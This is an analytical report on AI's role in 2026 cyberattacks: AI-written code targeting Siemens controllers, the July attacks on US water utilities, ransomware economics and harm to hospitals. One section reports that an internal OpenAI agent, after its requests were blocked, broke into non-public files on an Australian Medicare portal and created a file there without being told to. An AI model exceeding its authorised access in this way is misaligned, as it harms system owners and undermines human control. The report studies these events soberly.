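On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned of a campaign aimed directly at industrial equipment. None of the three attackers described so far interfered with a machine. The agencies' advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A, 2026), concerns a widely used family of controllers. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) lists water and wastewater among the sectors the agencies named.

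The activity the agencies confirmed was preparation. NSA (2026) describes "targeted reconnaissance and capability development" against controllers in the United States. The attackers were looking for controllers they could reach and using AI to write programs for attacking them. The agencies wrote that AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to develop such programs.

The agencies described damage only as a possibility. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, from The Record, reports that they said an attack on a poorly protected controller could disrupt processes, cause safety incidents or break equipment. They judged that the attackers were probably preparing "to cause operational effects" later, but did not identify them.

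Some coverage overstated the attacks on Siemens controllers. The headline of Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* suggests successful break-ins, but the article quotes Siemens as saying that there were no new flaws in the controllers. The company said the attackers were using new techniques against equipment that owners might have set up or run insecurely. Siemens has an obvious interest in saying so, but the agencies also cited known weaknesses.

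The warning came weeks after the July attacks on US water systems. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the AI-written code targets a type of device that had played a key role in those attacks, but this does not show that AI caused any of the disruption in July. The article also covers a reported four-day shutdown of a British power plant, again without evidence that AI played a part.

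The agencies' claim about expertise is still believable. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller, or study its technical manuals, to attack it successfully. A model that can explain the manual and draft the program removes much of that work. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial equipment, told The Record that preparation is the first half of an attack and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". If he is right, the absence of confirmed damage is only mildly reassuring.

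### An intrusion without a hostile attacker

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website without being told to. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. After several websites or pages blocked its requests, the agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Investigators have found no sign that it reached personal information. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the system had not been "in any way compromised". That goes too far, because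 OpenAI's email to the agency that runs the portal said the agent had created a file on the server.

The Medicare breach did little harm, but it shows that an AI agent can get into a live government system without a person directing the break-in. Hostile attackers may therefore begin to use AI this way, although CSIS had called their autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational" and Dragos had seen no attacker use AI to disrupt infrastructure without human direction.

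### What the incident record leaves out

In the four cases with detailed accounts, someone other than the victim discovered AI's role. Gambit and Amazon found the attackers' own files, while Anthropic and OpenAI examined activity on their own systems. A victim usually sees a strange login, missing data or a ransom note, and can't tell from these whether a person or a model wrote the program used in the attack. CSIS adds that AI-written code can lack the personal habits analysts use to recognise a particular attacker.

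A company that runs an AI can miss what it is doing. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only in August, during a review of its models' misbehaviour. It did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, and the agency's security team opened the message the next day, almost three months after the break-in.

The known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. Amazon learned so much because the attacker it studied had left plans and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. A more skilled attacker would be less likely to do that, so attacks in which AI helped an expert may be missing from the record. The known cases therefore cannot show whether AI mainly helps unskilled attackers.

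AI companies can see misuse of their own services and decide how much of it to publish. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no record of it. This helps explain why the detailed cases involve commercial services. The number of these cases is therefore poor evidence of how often attackers use open-weight models.

Dramatic cases are good advertising for security companies. Gambit, a new company, announced $61 million in funding at about the time it publicised the Mexican attacks. That does not make its findings wrong, and Dragos' study of the recovered files supports the part about the utility. But few companies would spend weeks documenting an attack in which AI turned out to be useless.

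More broadly, CSIS cites a CrowdStrike figure that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. As worded, this counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI made a difference to a particular attack. If a busy ransomware gang started using a chatbot to translate its emails, all its attacks would be counted, and the total could rise sharply even if the gang's capabilities hadn't changed.

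No case shows what would have happened without AI, because real attacks have no comparison group like the unaided participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Without AI, the Monterrey attacker might have stolen the same data more slowly, or might have given up. The attacker Amazon reported might have broken into 500 firewalls or 50. Specialists who have studied many intrusions can make informed guesses, and they mostly agree that AI saves time, but their agreement does not establish how much AI helped.

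The extortion campaign, the Mexican attacks and Amazon's case had all ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the attackers were using weaker models than the best ones available now. The failed login in Monterrey is good evidence of what stopped an attacker in January 2026, but it is a less reliable guide to what would stop one at the end of the year.

Small organisations are the hardest to find in these accounts. The only utility named is very large, and the 17 extortion victims remain anonymous. A town with no security staff is unlikely to keep detailed records of network activity or pay for an investigation after a break-in. If someone has already used AI to help attack such a town, it may well have restored its computers without learning that AI was involved.

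## What did the 2026 attacks on US water systems show?

Over a few days in late July 2026, attackers interfered with controllers at dozens of US water utilities. Several towns publicly described what had stopped working and how they coped, and their accounts give an unusually clear record of what a break-in does to a very small utility. The attacks are also relevant to how much AI matters, because attackers had already exploited the same weaknesses in 2023.

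### Almost five months of warnings

The United States and Iran had been at war since 28 February. In early March, EPA told water systems to limit their controllers' exposure to the internet and replace all default passwords, in advice reproduced in the Virginia Department of Health's *Alert from EPA* (2026). Federal agencies followed on 7 April with advisory AA26-097A, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They warned that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting internet-exposed controllers since at least March. Its targets included water systems, energy companies and local governments. A few victims had suffered disruption and lost money.

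The agencies updated the advisory on 22 July. By then the group was targeting controllers from at least three manufacturers, and it had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. An operator could see a normal display while the equipment was unsafe.

The attacks in Minnesota began four days later. Utilities had had almost five months to act on EPA's advice, yet dozens still had controllers that anyone could reach. Some may never have received the warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) reported that only about 420 water plants take part in WaterISAC, which passes security warnings to the sector. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology told the paper that under half a percent of the sector was paying attention to cybersecurity. That is too harsh, because it compares the 420 with all public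 water systems rather than community ones, and because a utility can read a public advisory without joining WaterISAC. Even so, 420 would be only about 1% of community systems.

Other operators heard the warnings but thought they didn't apply to them. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026), Chris Harris, head of the Arkansas Rural Water Association, described people who could not see why Iran would care about a town of 300. After the attacks were reported, the association urged its members to take exposed controllers offline, but Harris was unsure how many did.

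### From Minnesota to at least a dozen states

Minnesota's state IT agency announced on 28 July that a coordinated attack had targeted more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July, according to *Trump blames Minnesota for water systems cyber attack* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2026). Not all of them lost service. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reported that the agency counted every system where investigators confirmed malicious activity, even if customers noticed nothing. The state keeps most of the names confidential, and WNOV 860 (2026) could list only Braham, Maple Plain, Plymouth and South St. Paul.

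Published counts of the states affected range from seven to twelve, mainly because they come from different dates. The count of seven is from an alert the FBI issued with EPA on 30 July, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), and covers states where utilities had reported incidents since 27 July. On 1 August Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which were still operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

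On 5 August, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (CBS News) cited unnamed sources for the figure of at least 12 states, and The Philadelphia Inquirer gave the same number on 10 August. *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks* (Greig, 2026) put the count at more than 100 organisations in at least 12 states by 4 September. Even if all of these were water utilities, they would be only about 0.15% of the country's community water and wastewater systems. The share among utilities with exposed controllers must be higher, but the public counts do not include it.

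Specialists described the scale of the attacks differently. In *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, said he could not recall so many targets "at once with operational impact". He also knew of victims outside the water sector. In PBS News Hour's *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*, the former FBI cyber official Cynthia Kaiser said attackers had caused disruption in very few cases. Both may be right, since even a dozen disrupted utilities in one week would be unusual.

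### What happened in Braham

On the morning of 27 July, an operator in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis, noticed that the water tower needed refilling but the well was not pumping. Mayor Nate George told MPR News that the plant had power but no working controls. At about 9:30 a.m. the city announced that its treatment plant was offline for an unknown reason, and a few hours later it blamed a cyberattack. The attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped both the well and the plant, according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026).

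Residents still had running water while the plant was down because the water tower supplied them by gravity. But nothing was refilling the tower, so the city asked people to use less water for a few hours to keep it from running out.

Accounts of the repair differ slightly. George said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes. McLaughlin reported that the interruption lasted a couple of hours and that workers restored the flow by taking manual control of the pump. Either way, Braham was fortunate that someone noticed early and knew how to run the plant without its usual controls. A town with less water in its tower, or with its only operator on holiday, could have run out of water.

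The attack continued to make extra work for Braham after the water came back. The city disconnected the plant from the internet, and in early August its two-person public works department was still running the plant by hand. George explained in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) that nobody could change the treatment without being in the building. Hiring another person or buying security technology would strain the city's budget.

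Plymouth, with about 80,000 residents, had more staff to send out. It lost communications with two water towers and several lift stations, which pump sewage uphill so it can keep flowing. Extra staff visited the sites to check that they were working, and the city had restored communications by Tuesday afternoon. South St. Paul also switched to manual operation. Maple Plain declared a local emergency to speed up its response, although its water and wastewater services continued.

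### Pressure, flooding and boil-water notices

Some utilities elsewhere had worse problems. The FBI and EPA received reports of flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell customers to boil their water before anyone has found contamination.

Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reported that some utilities did issue such notices. Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued a brief one after a pumping station failed overnight. WaterISAC said the attacks had forced utilities into "sustained manual operations", which suggests some took much longer than Braham to recover.

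Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. That matches what the Minnesota cities said. More worryingly, at least one organisation found unauthorised changes to the programs on its controllers at several sites. Operators may not notice such changes, whereas they know at once that something is wrong when they are locked out of a controller.

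### Who was responsible?

Advisory AA26-097A, which covers activity up to 22 July, blamed a group affiliated with Iran. The FBI and EPA did not name an attacker in their 30 July alert. Minnesota's IT agency saw similarities in the timing and technology of the attacks in that state, but had not established that the same attacker was behind them all.

On 31 July, The Philadelphia Inquirer cited several US officials as saying that intelligence agencies privately believed Iran was "likely" responsible. By 10 August, the newspaper reported that the agencies were confident the attackers belonged to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its armed forces. The agencies had not formally attributed the attacks, partly because they still disagreed about which group within the Guard was responsible. One source added that officials might be reluctant to contradict the president.

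President Trump said on 31 July that he did not think there had been an Iranian cyberattack, and he blamed Minnesota, calling its officials "grossly incompetent". When Sherman and Jacobson asked the White House for evidence, a spokesperson referred them to the president's remarks. Minnesota's failings could explain why its utilities were vulnerable, but not who attacked them or why utilities in at least six other states had similar trouble that week.

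Later reports strengthened the case against Iran without settling it. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, cited Check Point's finding that a group called APT Iran had claimed the Minnesota attacks. The agencies list that name as an alias of CyberAv3ngers, a Guard-linked group they blame for attacks on water systems in 2023. The claim is weak evidence, though, because a group that wants publicity can claim an attack it did not carry out. In September the State Department offered $10 million for information on Amir Yaryab, who it says leads the Guard's cyber command and controls CyberAv3ngers, but the offer is not a formal finding about the July attacks.

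At least one intrusion from the same weeks appears to have been unrelated. A Kansas company that makes controllers for wastewater plants discovered a breach on 31 July, and a ransomware group that says it works for profit later published what it said were nearly 850,000 of the company's files. The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, quotes a co-owner as saying that the FBI considered the attack opportunistic. Investigators could easily overstate the size of the Iranian campaign if they attributed every water-related break-in that summer to it.

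### Is there any sign of AI?

No public evidence ties AI to the July attacks. The FBI and EPA did not mention it in their alert, nor did the agencies that described the attackers' methods in AA26-097A. The closest thing to a link is the separate August warning that attackers were using AI to write programs targeting Siemens controllers. But the FBI had seen the July tampering only on another manufacturer's controllers, and TechCentral.ie reported that it was unclear whether the same groups were involved.

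A connection is still possible, because the Iranian group described in AA26-097A had also targeted Siemens controllers and the FBI may know more than it has published. But until someone produces evidence, the July attacks should not appear on a list of AI-enabled attacks.

### The same weaknesses worked in 2023

The July attacks are easy to explain without AI. Alec Davison, an analyst at WaterISAC, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the attackers used unsophisticated tactics on exposed controllers that often had weak passwords or none. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos saw the same pattern in March and in Minnesota, where the attackers picked small utilities whose exposed controllers still had default passwords.

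Contractors help explain how the attackers reached so many utilities in two days. Many small and medium-sized utilities pay an outside firm to set up their controls, and some of these firms leave default passwords in place. The FBI noted that several victims had similar setups from third parties, which may have let the attackers use the same method against a contractor's other customers.

The best comparison is with Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where attackers interfered with a pumping station in November 2023 and made its equipment display anti-Israel messages. The attack was part of a campaign that compromised at least 75 devices. AISI's tests suggest that chatbots were poor at this kind of work at the time. Yet according to the FBI and its partners, the attackers also replaced the working programs on controllers with malicious ones. Tampering with a controller's program is therefore not a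 sign that an attacker used AI.

Attackers also got into five Polish water plants in 2025, so the problem is not limited to the United States. Those cases are weaker evidence about AI, because criminals were already using it in break-ins by then.

The 2026 campaign was probably larger than the one in 2023, but that doesn't show that AI was the reason. The two totals count different things, since one utility can own several of the 75 devices. The 2023 attackers also concentrated on a single Israeli-made brand, while the 2026 attackers targeted much more common equipment, during a war that gave Iran a stronger reason to attack.

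Cedar Rapids, Iowa, shows how much internet access mattered. Its water system serves about 135,000 people, far more than Braham's, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it was largely insulated from the attacks because it is not connected to the internet. Roy Hesemann, the city's utilities director, had refused repeated advice to connect it. Even with better AI, the attackers would have needed another way in, such as a contractor's laptop. The drawback of staying offline, as Braham has found, is that someone has to go to the plant to change anything.

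### Where AI could still make a difference

AI could nevertheless increase the danger to utilities that are already easy to break into. Once attackers get into a controller, they need little knowledge of the plant to lock out the operator. They need more to create an unsafe condition while the display looks normal, and the knowledge needed varies with the equipment. If AI supplies some of that knowledge, as the agencies' August warning implies, attackers who could already get in may be able to do more harm.

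AI could also increase the number of attackers. The July suspects work for a government and have been breaking into water systems for years, so AI may have added little to their abilities. A small criminal gang or a lone activist has much more to gain from it. Amazon did not report that the attacker in its firewall case interfered with industrial equipment, but others with similar abilities may want to stop pumps.

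The explanation without AI clearly fits the July attacks better. It accounts for the easy entry, the number of victims and the modest damage, and it rests on what investigators have reported. The prediction that AI will multiply such attacks is plausible, but a campaign by an experienced state group is a poor test of it. Similar attacks by people with no government backing and no history of attacking industrial equipment would be much stronger evidence, especially if investigators recovered the attackers' files, as Gambit did in Mexico.

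The cheapest defence against both Iranian officers and novices with a chatbot is for utilities to take their controllers off the public internet, which closes this route of attack. More attackers would mainly leave utilities less time to do so, and in 2026 almost five months was not enough for dozens of them.

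## Does cheaper intrusion make small organisations worth attacking?

Most ransomware gangs want money, and a village utility or a small clinic has little of it. This has protected some small organisations, because a skilled intruder could earn more elsewhere. If AI can do most of the work for a few dollars, that protection weakens. The arithmetic is sound, but AI does not reduce all of a criminal's costs, and ransomware data up to the third quarter of 2026 do not clearly show a move towards smaller victims.

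### The arithmetic of a ransom

An attacker who wants money gains from trying a target when the chance of payment times the payment exceeds the cost of trying:

profit per target = (chance of payment × payment) − cost of trying

The chance of payment is the share of attempted targets that end up paying. If an attacker gets into one target in ten and one in five of those victims pays, the chance is 2%. The payment is what the victim hands over, which is often less than the first demand. The cost of trying is what the attacker spends on each target, whether or not the attack succeeds, including working time, AI fees and a share of any preparation costs.

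In an invented example, if each target has a 2% chance of paying $20,000, it is worth $400 to the attacker on average.

| | Human labour | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| Average income per target | $400 | $400 |
| Cost of trying | $500 | $50 |
| Profit or loss per target | −$100 | +$350 |
| Smallest payment that covers the cost | $25,000 | $2,500 |

An attacker who relies on human labour loses money on small organisations and leaves them alone. Machine time makes these organisations profitable to attack, along with victims that can pay only a tenth as much.

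The example also shows why basic precautions still help. If they cut the chance of payment from 2% to 0.2%, the attacker can expect only $40 from the target, less than the $50 of machine time needed for the attack.

### What an attempt costs

A full run on AISI's office range cost roughly $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. A human expert would need 20 hours, which would cost $500 at a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour.

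The price covers one run, whether or not the attack succeeds, and none of these four models reached the end of the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro was by far the cheapest and also made the least progress. If a model cost $85 a run and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each success would cost about $283. Even then, a criminal would have to get into the network, avoid any defenders and persuade someone to pay.

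AISI also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which makes the price difference easier to interpret. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28.

AI prices are also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for Epoch AI, they estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year. The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

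Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for real costs, and none of their five tests involves breaking into a network. If the 13-fold yearly fall did apply to intrusion, $50 of machine time would cost about $4 a year later. That would add only $46 to the $350 profit from the easy targets in the example, but it would make the better-protected target, worth $40, profitable.

For easy targets, the amount of human work an attack still requires matters more than the price of AI. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people using AI each intervened about 57 times in an eight-hour session. Labour is still the main expense for an attacker who has to supervise AI that closely.

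### Why most people escape attack

Long before these models existed, economists of computer security were asking why most internet users appear to get through each year unharmed, even though many people neglect basic precautions. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), explain this by the attacker's average return. An attack on a million people is profitable only if it brings in more money than it costs to attack all of them, including those who yield nothing.

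In their example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many insecure habits therefore go unexploited. AI could weaken this protection, because looking up small facts about many strangers is tedious for a person but costs little with a model.

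A related Microsoft paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each victim. An attacker who has to work on each victim needs unusually valuable ones and a way to recognise them. A small town is rarely worth that effort, but it was always exposed to low-cost, indiscriminate attacks, which helps explain why criminals were already hitting small organisations before AI.

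*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could let attackers tailor their efforts to each victim at close to the cost of a mass attack. The paper models the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an attack on it. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. If AI cuts the initial cost, less common software becomes worth attacking.

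AI's mistakes are only a small obstacle in this model. If a tenth of attempts fail because the AI has reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether AI could raise the profit from each victim. They gave models half a million emails from 150 employees of the collapsed energy company Enron. The AI found about twice as many passwords as ordinary scanning software, with fewer false alarms, and without human help it found personal secrets that a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing the emails with AI cost $60 to $100, less than a dollar per employee, compared with $1.50 in total for the ordinary software. The researchers still considered some of their attacks too expensive to use widely in May 2025. They also judged models worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, but that judgement looks too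 cautious given what later models can do.

Mehta makes a similar argument about water in *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks*. The sector's division into many thousands of separate systems made attacking it more laborious, and Mehta argues that AI agents reduce that labor. The equipment varies much less than the ownership. Of 713 federal security advisories affecting the water sector from 2010 to July 2026, 51% concerned products from four manufacturers, so an attacker can reuse some preparation from one utility to the next. However, the advisories do not show how much of this equipment utilities have installed, and the same controller can be set up differently at each site.

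Internet-exposed controllers already took little effort to attack. The attackers who reached Aliquippa's pumping station in 2023 also hit a brewery and an aquatics centre, because they were looking for a type of device rather than a type of victim. Mehta's argument is stronger for utilities where the attacker has to work out an unfamiliar network, as in Monterrey.

Insurers and security companies use quantitative risk models to estimate how often an organisation will suffer an attack and how much it will lose. Hinton (2026) reports in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* that the security company GuidePoint wants some of these models to stop treating an attacker's effort as a limit. GuidePoint expects more frequent losses at organisations once too small or obscure to justify a human attacker's time, but Hinton gives no figure for the increase.

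GuidePoint cites a case in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against servers running a print-management program. After launching the campaign, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the campaign hit 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker can't have spent much effort on each break-in. But automated attacks could also spread quickly before AI, and we can't tell from the speed of the break-ins how many victims paid.

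### Costs that AI does not cut

After breaking in, attackers still have to negotiate with the victim, turn the cryptocurrency into usable money and avoid arrest. AI can help with the negotiation, as in the extortion campaign where attackers used Claude to set the demands and write the threats. It does much less to reduce the risk that a money launderer cheats the gang or that the police identify its members, and attacking more victims gives investigators more evidence.

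These costs can set a minimum ransom worth pursuing, which cheaper AI cannot lower. In the invented example, 1,000 targets lead to 100 break-ins and 20 payments totalling $400,000. Suppose each break-in takes $1,500 of human time to follow up, and launderers keep a fifth of the money. The attacker's profit then falls from $350 to $120 per target. Even if the machine time were free, the average payment would have to exceed about $9,400 for the attacker to profit.

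A gang with few people also has to choose which victims to spend time on. Coveware, which handles ransom cases for victims, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of incidents end without a payment, and that its clients' median payment was $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026. If one victim in five pays that amount, a break-in is worth about $80,000 on average. At the same rate, breaking into a small organisation that could pay $20,000 is worth $4,000. A gang that can handle only ten negotiations a month would choose larger victims, even when small ones are profitable. AI would change this choice mainly by automating the work after the break-in as well, or by bringing in new criminals who cannot break into larger organisations.

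Cheap access to many victims has also disappointed criminals before. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows the gang Clop, which repeatedly stole data from many organisations at once, each time through a single software flaw. The last column here is the product of Coveware's estimates.

| Clop campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number paying |
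|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | More than 100 | Nearly 25% | About 25 |
| March 2023 | 100 to 150 | Nearly 20% | 20 to 30 |
| Later in 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

The third campaign affected roughly twenty times as many organisations as the first but produced only two or three times as many payments. A fifth campaign in 2025 also earned little, although the stolen data were often sensitive and victims generally could not tell what was missing. Coveware attributes this to victims having learned that, even after paying, they still have to notify regulators and the people affected, and the thieves may keep the data.

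Clop's record is weaker evidence about attacks that lock a hospital out of its computers, because these campaigns only stole data. Coveware says that locking systems has always been the more effective way to get paid. GuidePoint also says that stolen engineering files create less pressure to pay than customers' personal data, which patient records more closely resemble.

Poor victims may be unable to pay. That lowers attackers' average income, but it protects a particular town only if attackers can tell in advance that the town has no money. When an attempt takes almost no money or effort, they have less reason to check first. An insured town may also be able to pay more than its budget alone would allow. GuidePoint notes that many of its clients carry cyber insurance and that this can affect their decisions.

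### Attackers who do not want money

This calculation does not apply to a government trying to frighten or disrupt another country. Stopping a pump may be worth the effort even if nobody pays, and the attackers draw salaries either way. The limits on such a campaign are the number of trained staff and whether the government wants to attack at all.

AI could ease attackers' shortage of staff by letting the same team handle more targets. Carlini and colleagues expected governments to benefit little because they already have the resources they need, but that argument seems more convincing for one important target than for hundreds of small ones. Cheaper AI doesn't affect attackers' intent in the same way. The 2026 attacks on US water systems, for instance, came during a war.

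### Are ransomware victims getting smaller?

Ransomware attacks have become more common. In the third quarter of 2026, GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 victims named on ransomware gangs' websites, 75% more than a year earlier. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research company Comparitech separately counted 2,627 claimed attacks, also a record, with significant increases in health care and education. Both counts depend on claims by criminals, who may lie and who often remove the names of victims that pay.

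The number of active gangs in GuidePoint's count rose from 76 to 112. The average gang named about 25 victims, up from about 21 a year earlier, so most of the increase in victims came with new gangs. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Check Point's data, where the ten largest gangs accounted for less than half of the activity. AI making it easier to become an extortionist could explain this pattern, but so could large gangs breaking up into smaller ones.

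The evidence on victim size is much weaker. *Three-quarters of Ransomware Attacks Target Mid-Market Firms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a finding by the risk-rating company Black Kite, but a single percentage cannot show a change over time. Mid-market firms are also a poor proxy for a water system serving 500 people.

British data have a similar problem. *Over 300 UK Firms Hit by Ransomware in a Year* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than half of 323 victims were small or medium-sized firms. Almost all British firms are that size, so if the share is only a little over half, a large firm was far more likely to become a victim than a smaller one. Small firms may also be less likely to report an attack.

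*Ransomware attacks hit SMBs harder than ever* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes small and medium businesses suffering more than before. That could be true even if criminals haven't changed how they choose victims, because a record number of victims would normally include a record number of small ones.

A shift towards smaller victims might show up in ransom payments, since smaller victims should pay less, but Coveware's median payment has varied too much to show one. The changes it reports imply medians of about $140,000 in the third quarter of 2025, $325,000 in the fourth, about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and $400,000 in the third. Coveware thinks criminals are pressing mid-sized organisations harder while large ones refuse to pay multimillion-dollar ransoms. Large organisations are still attractive targets. *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million*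 (Pogorelec, 2026) reports these figures from a study by the security company Sophos.

GuidePoint's own cases suggest that each victim may be worth less to criminals than a year ago. It handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, and about six clients paid an average of $321,000. A year earlier, nine of 18 had paid an average of $240,000. Average income per negotiation therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. With so few cases, a handful of clients deciding differently could reverse the result. If the fall holds more widely, gangs need either more victims or lower costs to earn the same amount, which gives them a reason to use AI on targets they used to ignore.

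There is also no sign yet of a general surge in attacks on individuals. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable rise in the share of US adults affected by cyber incidents since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. But three months is a short time, and the polls covered individuals rather than utilities and hospitals.

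## What harm follows when a hospital or a city loses its systems?

Ransomware attacks on hospitals delay treatment, and the best available research suggests that they kill some patients. City governments that lose their computers usually face weeks of missed payments, closed courts and unreachable records. Most of the research covers attacks from before 2022, when AI was of little use to intruders, and AI had no known role in the later hospital and city cases. The findings are still relevant to AI-enabled attacks, because losing its records harms a hospital in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the malware.

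### How a computer failure reaches the patient

Hospital staff who lose their computers go back to paper. *When all computers shut down*, an account of an attack on a general hospital in Israel, describes staff writing orders by hand and passing on blood test results manually. The hospital stopped elective surgery until staff knew that the ventilators, intensive care monitors and operating rooms were undamaged. Ambulance crews took people with mild and moderate injuries elsewhere when they could.

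A hospital that loses its systems can stay open by using paper records, but they are slow and leave gaps. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries. Without records, a doctor may not know that a patient is allergic to a drug or takes blood thinners. If staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. Laboratories mixed up names and case numbers on samples. Surgeons could not see earlier scans, which in spinal surgery raises the risk of operating at the wrong level of the spine. Some cancer specialists had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory.

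A hospital that cannot scan or test quickly may turn ambulances away. This is often the safer choice, because a stroke patient needs a brain scan before doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug. But the journey takes longer, and the next hospital gets more crowded.

The review is useful for learning what can go wrong, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often. It lists 316 harms, 184 of them from Reddit posts. Clinicians checked that the posts were relevant but could not confirm the anonymous stories. Many other errors may never be recorded, because hospitals usually log mistakes on the same computers that the attack has disabled.

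### How many patients die?

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which linked a database of US ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%.

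In an earlier version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. For each attack, they compared patients who were in hospital that day with patients discharged during the previous five weeks. The first group is naturally sicker, since it includes everyone not yet well enough to leave. To account for this, they made the same comparison at other hospitals in the state and measured how much larger the difference was at the attacked hospitals. They left out the nearest hospitals, which may have been taking in diverted patients.

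About 3.5% of the patients in the comparison groups died in hospital. If the final version used a similar baseline, a rise of 34–38% means roughly one extra death for every 80 Medicare patients who were in hospital when an attack started. Straw and colleagues report the study's total as 69 to 76 extra deaths over six years, or about one per attack. That total excludes younger patients and those with private insurance.

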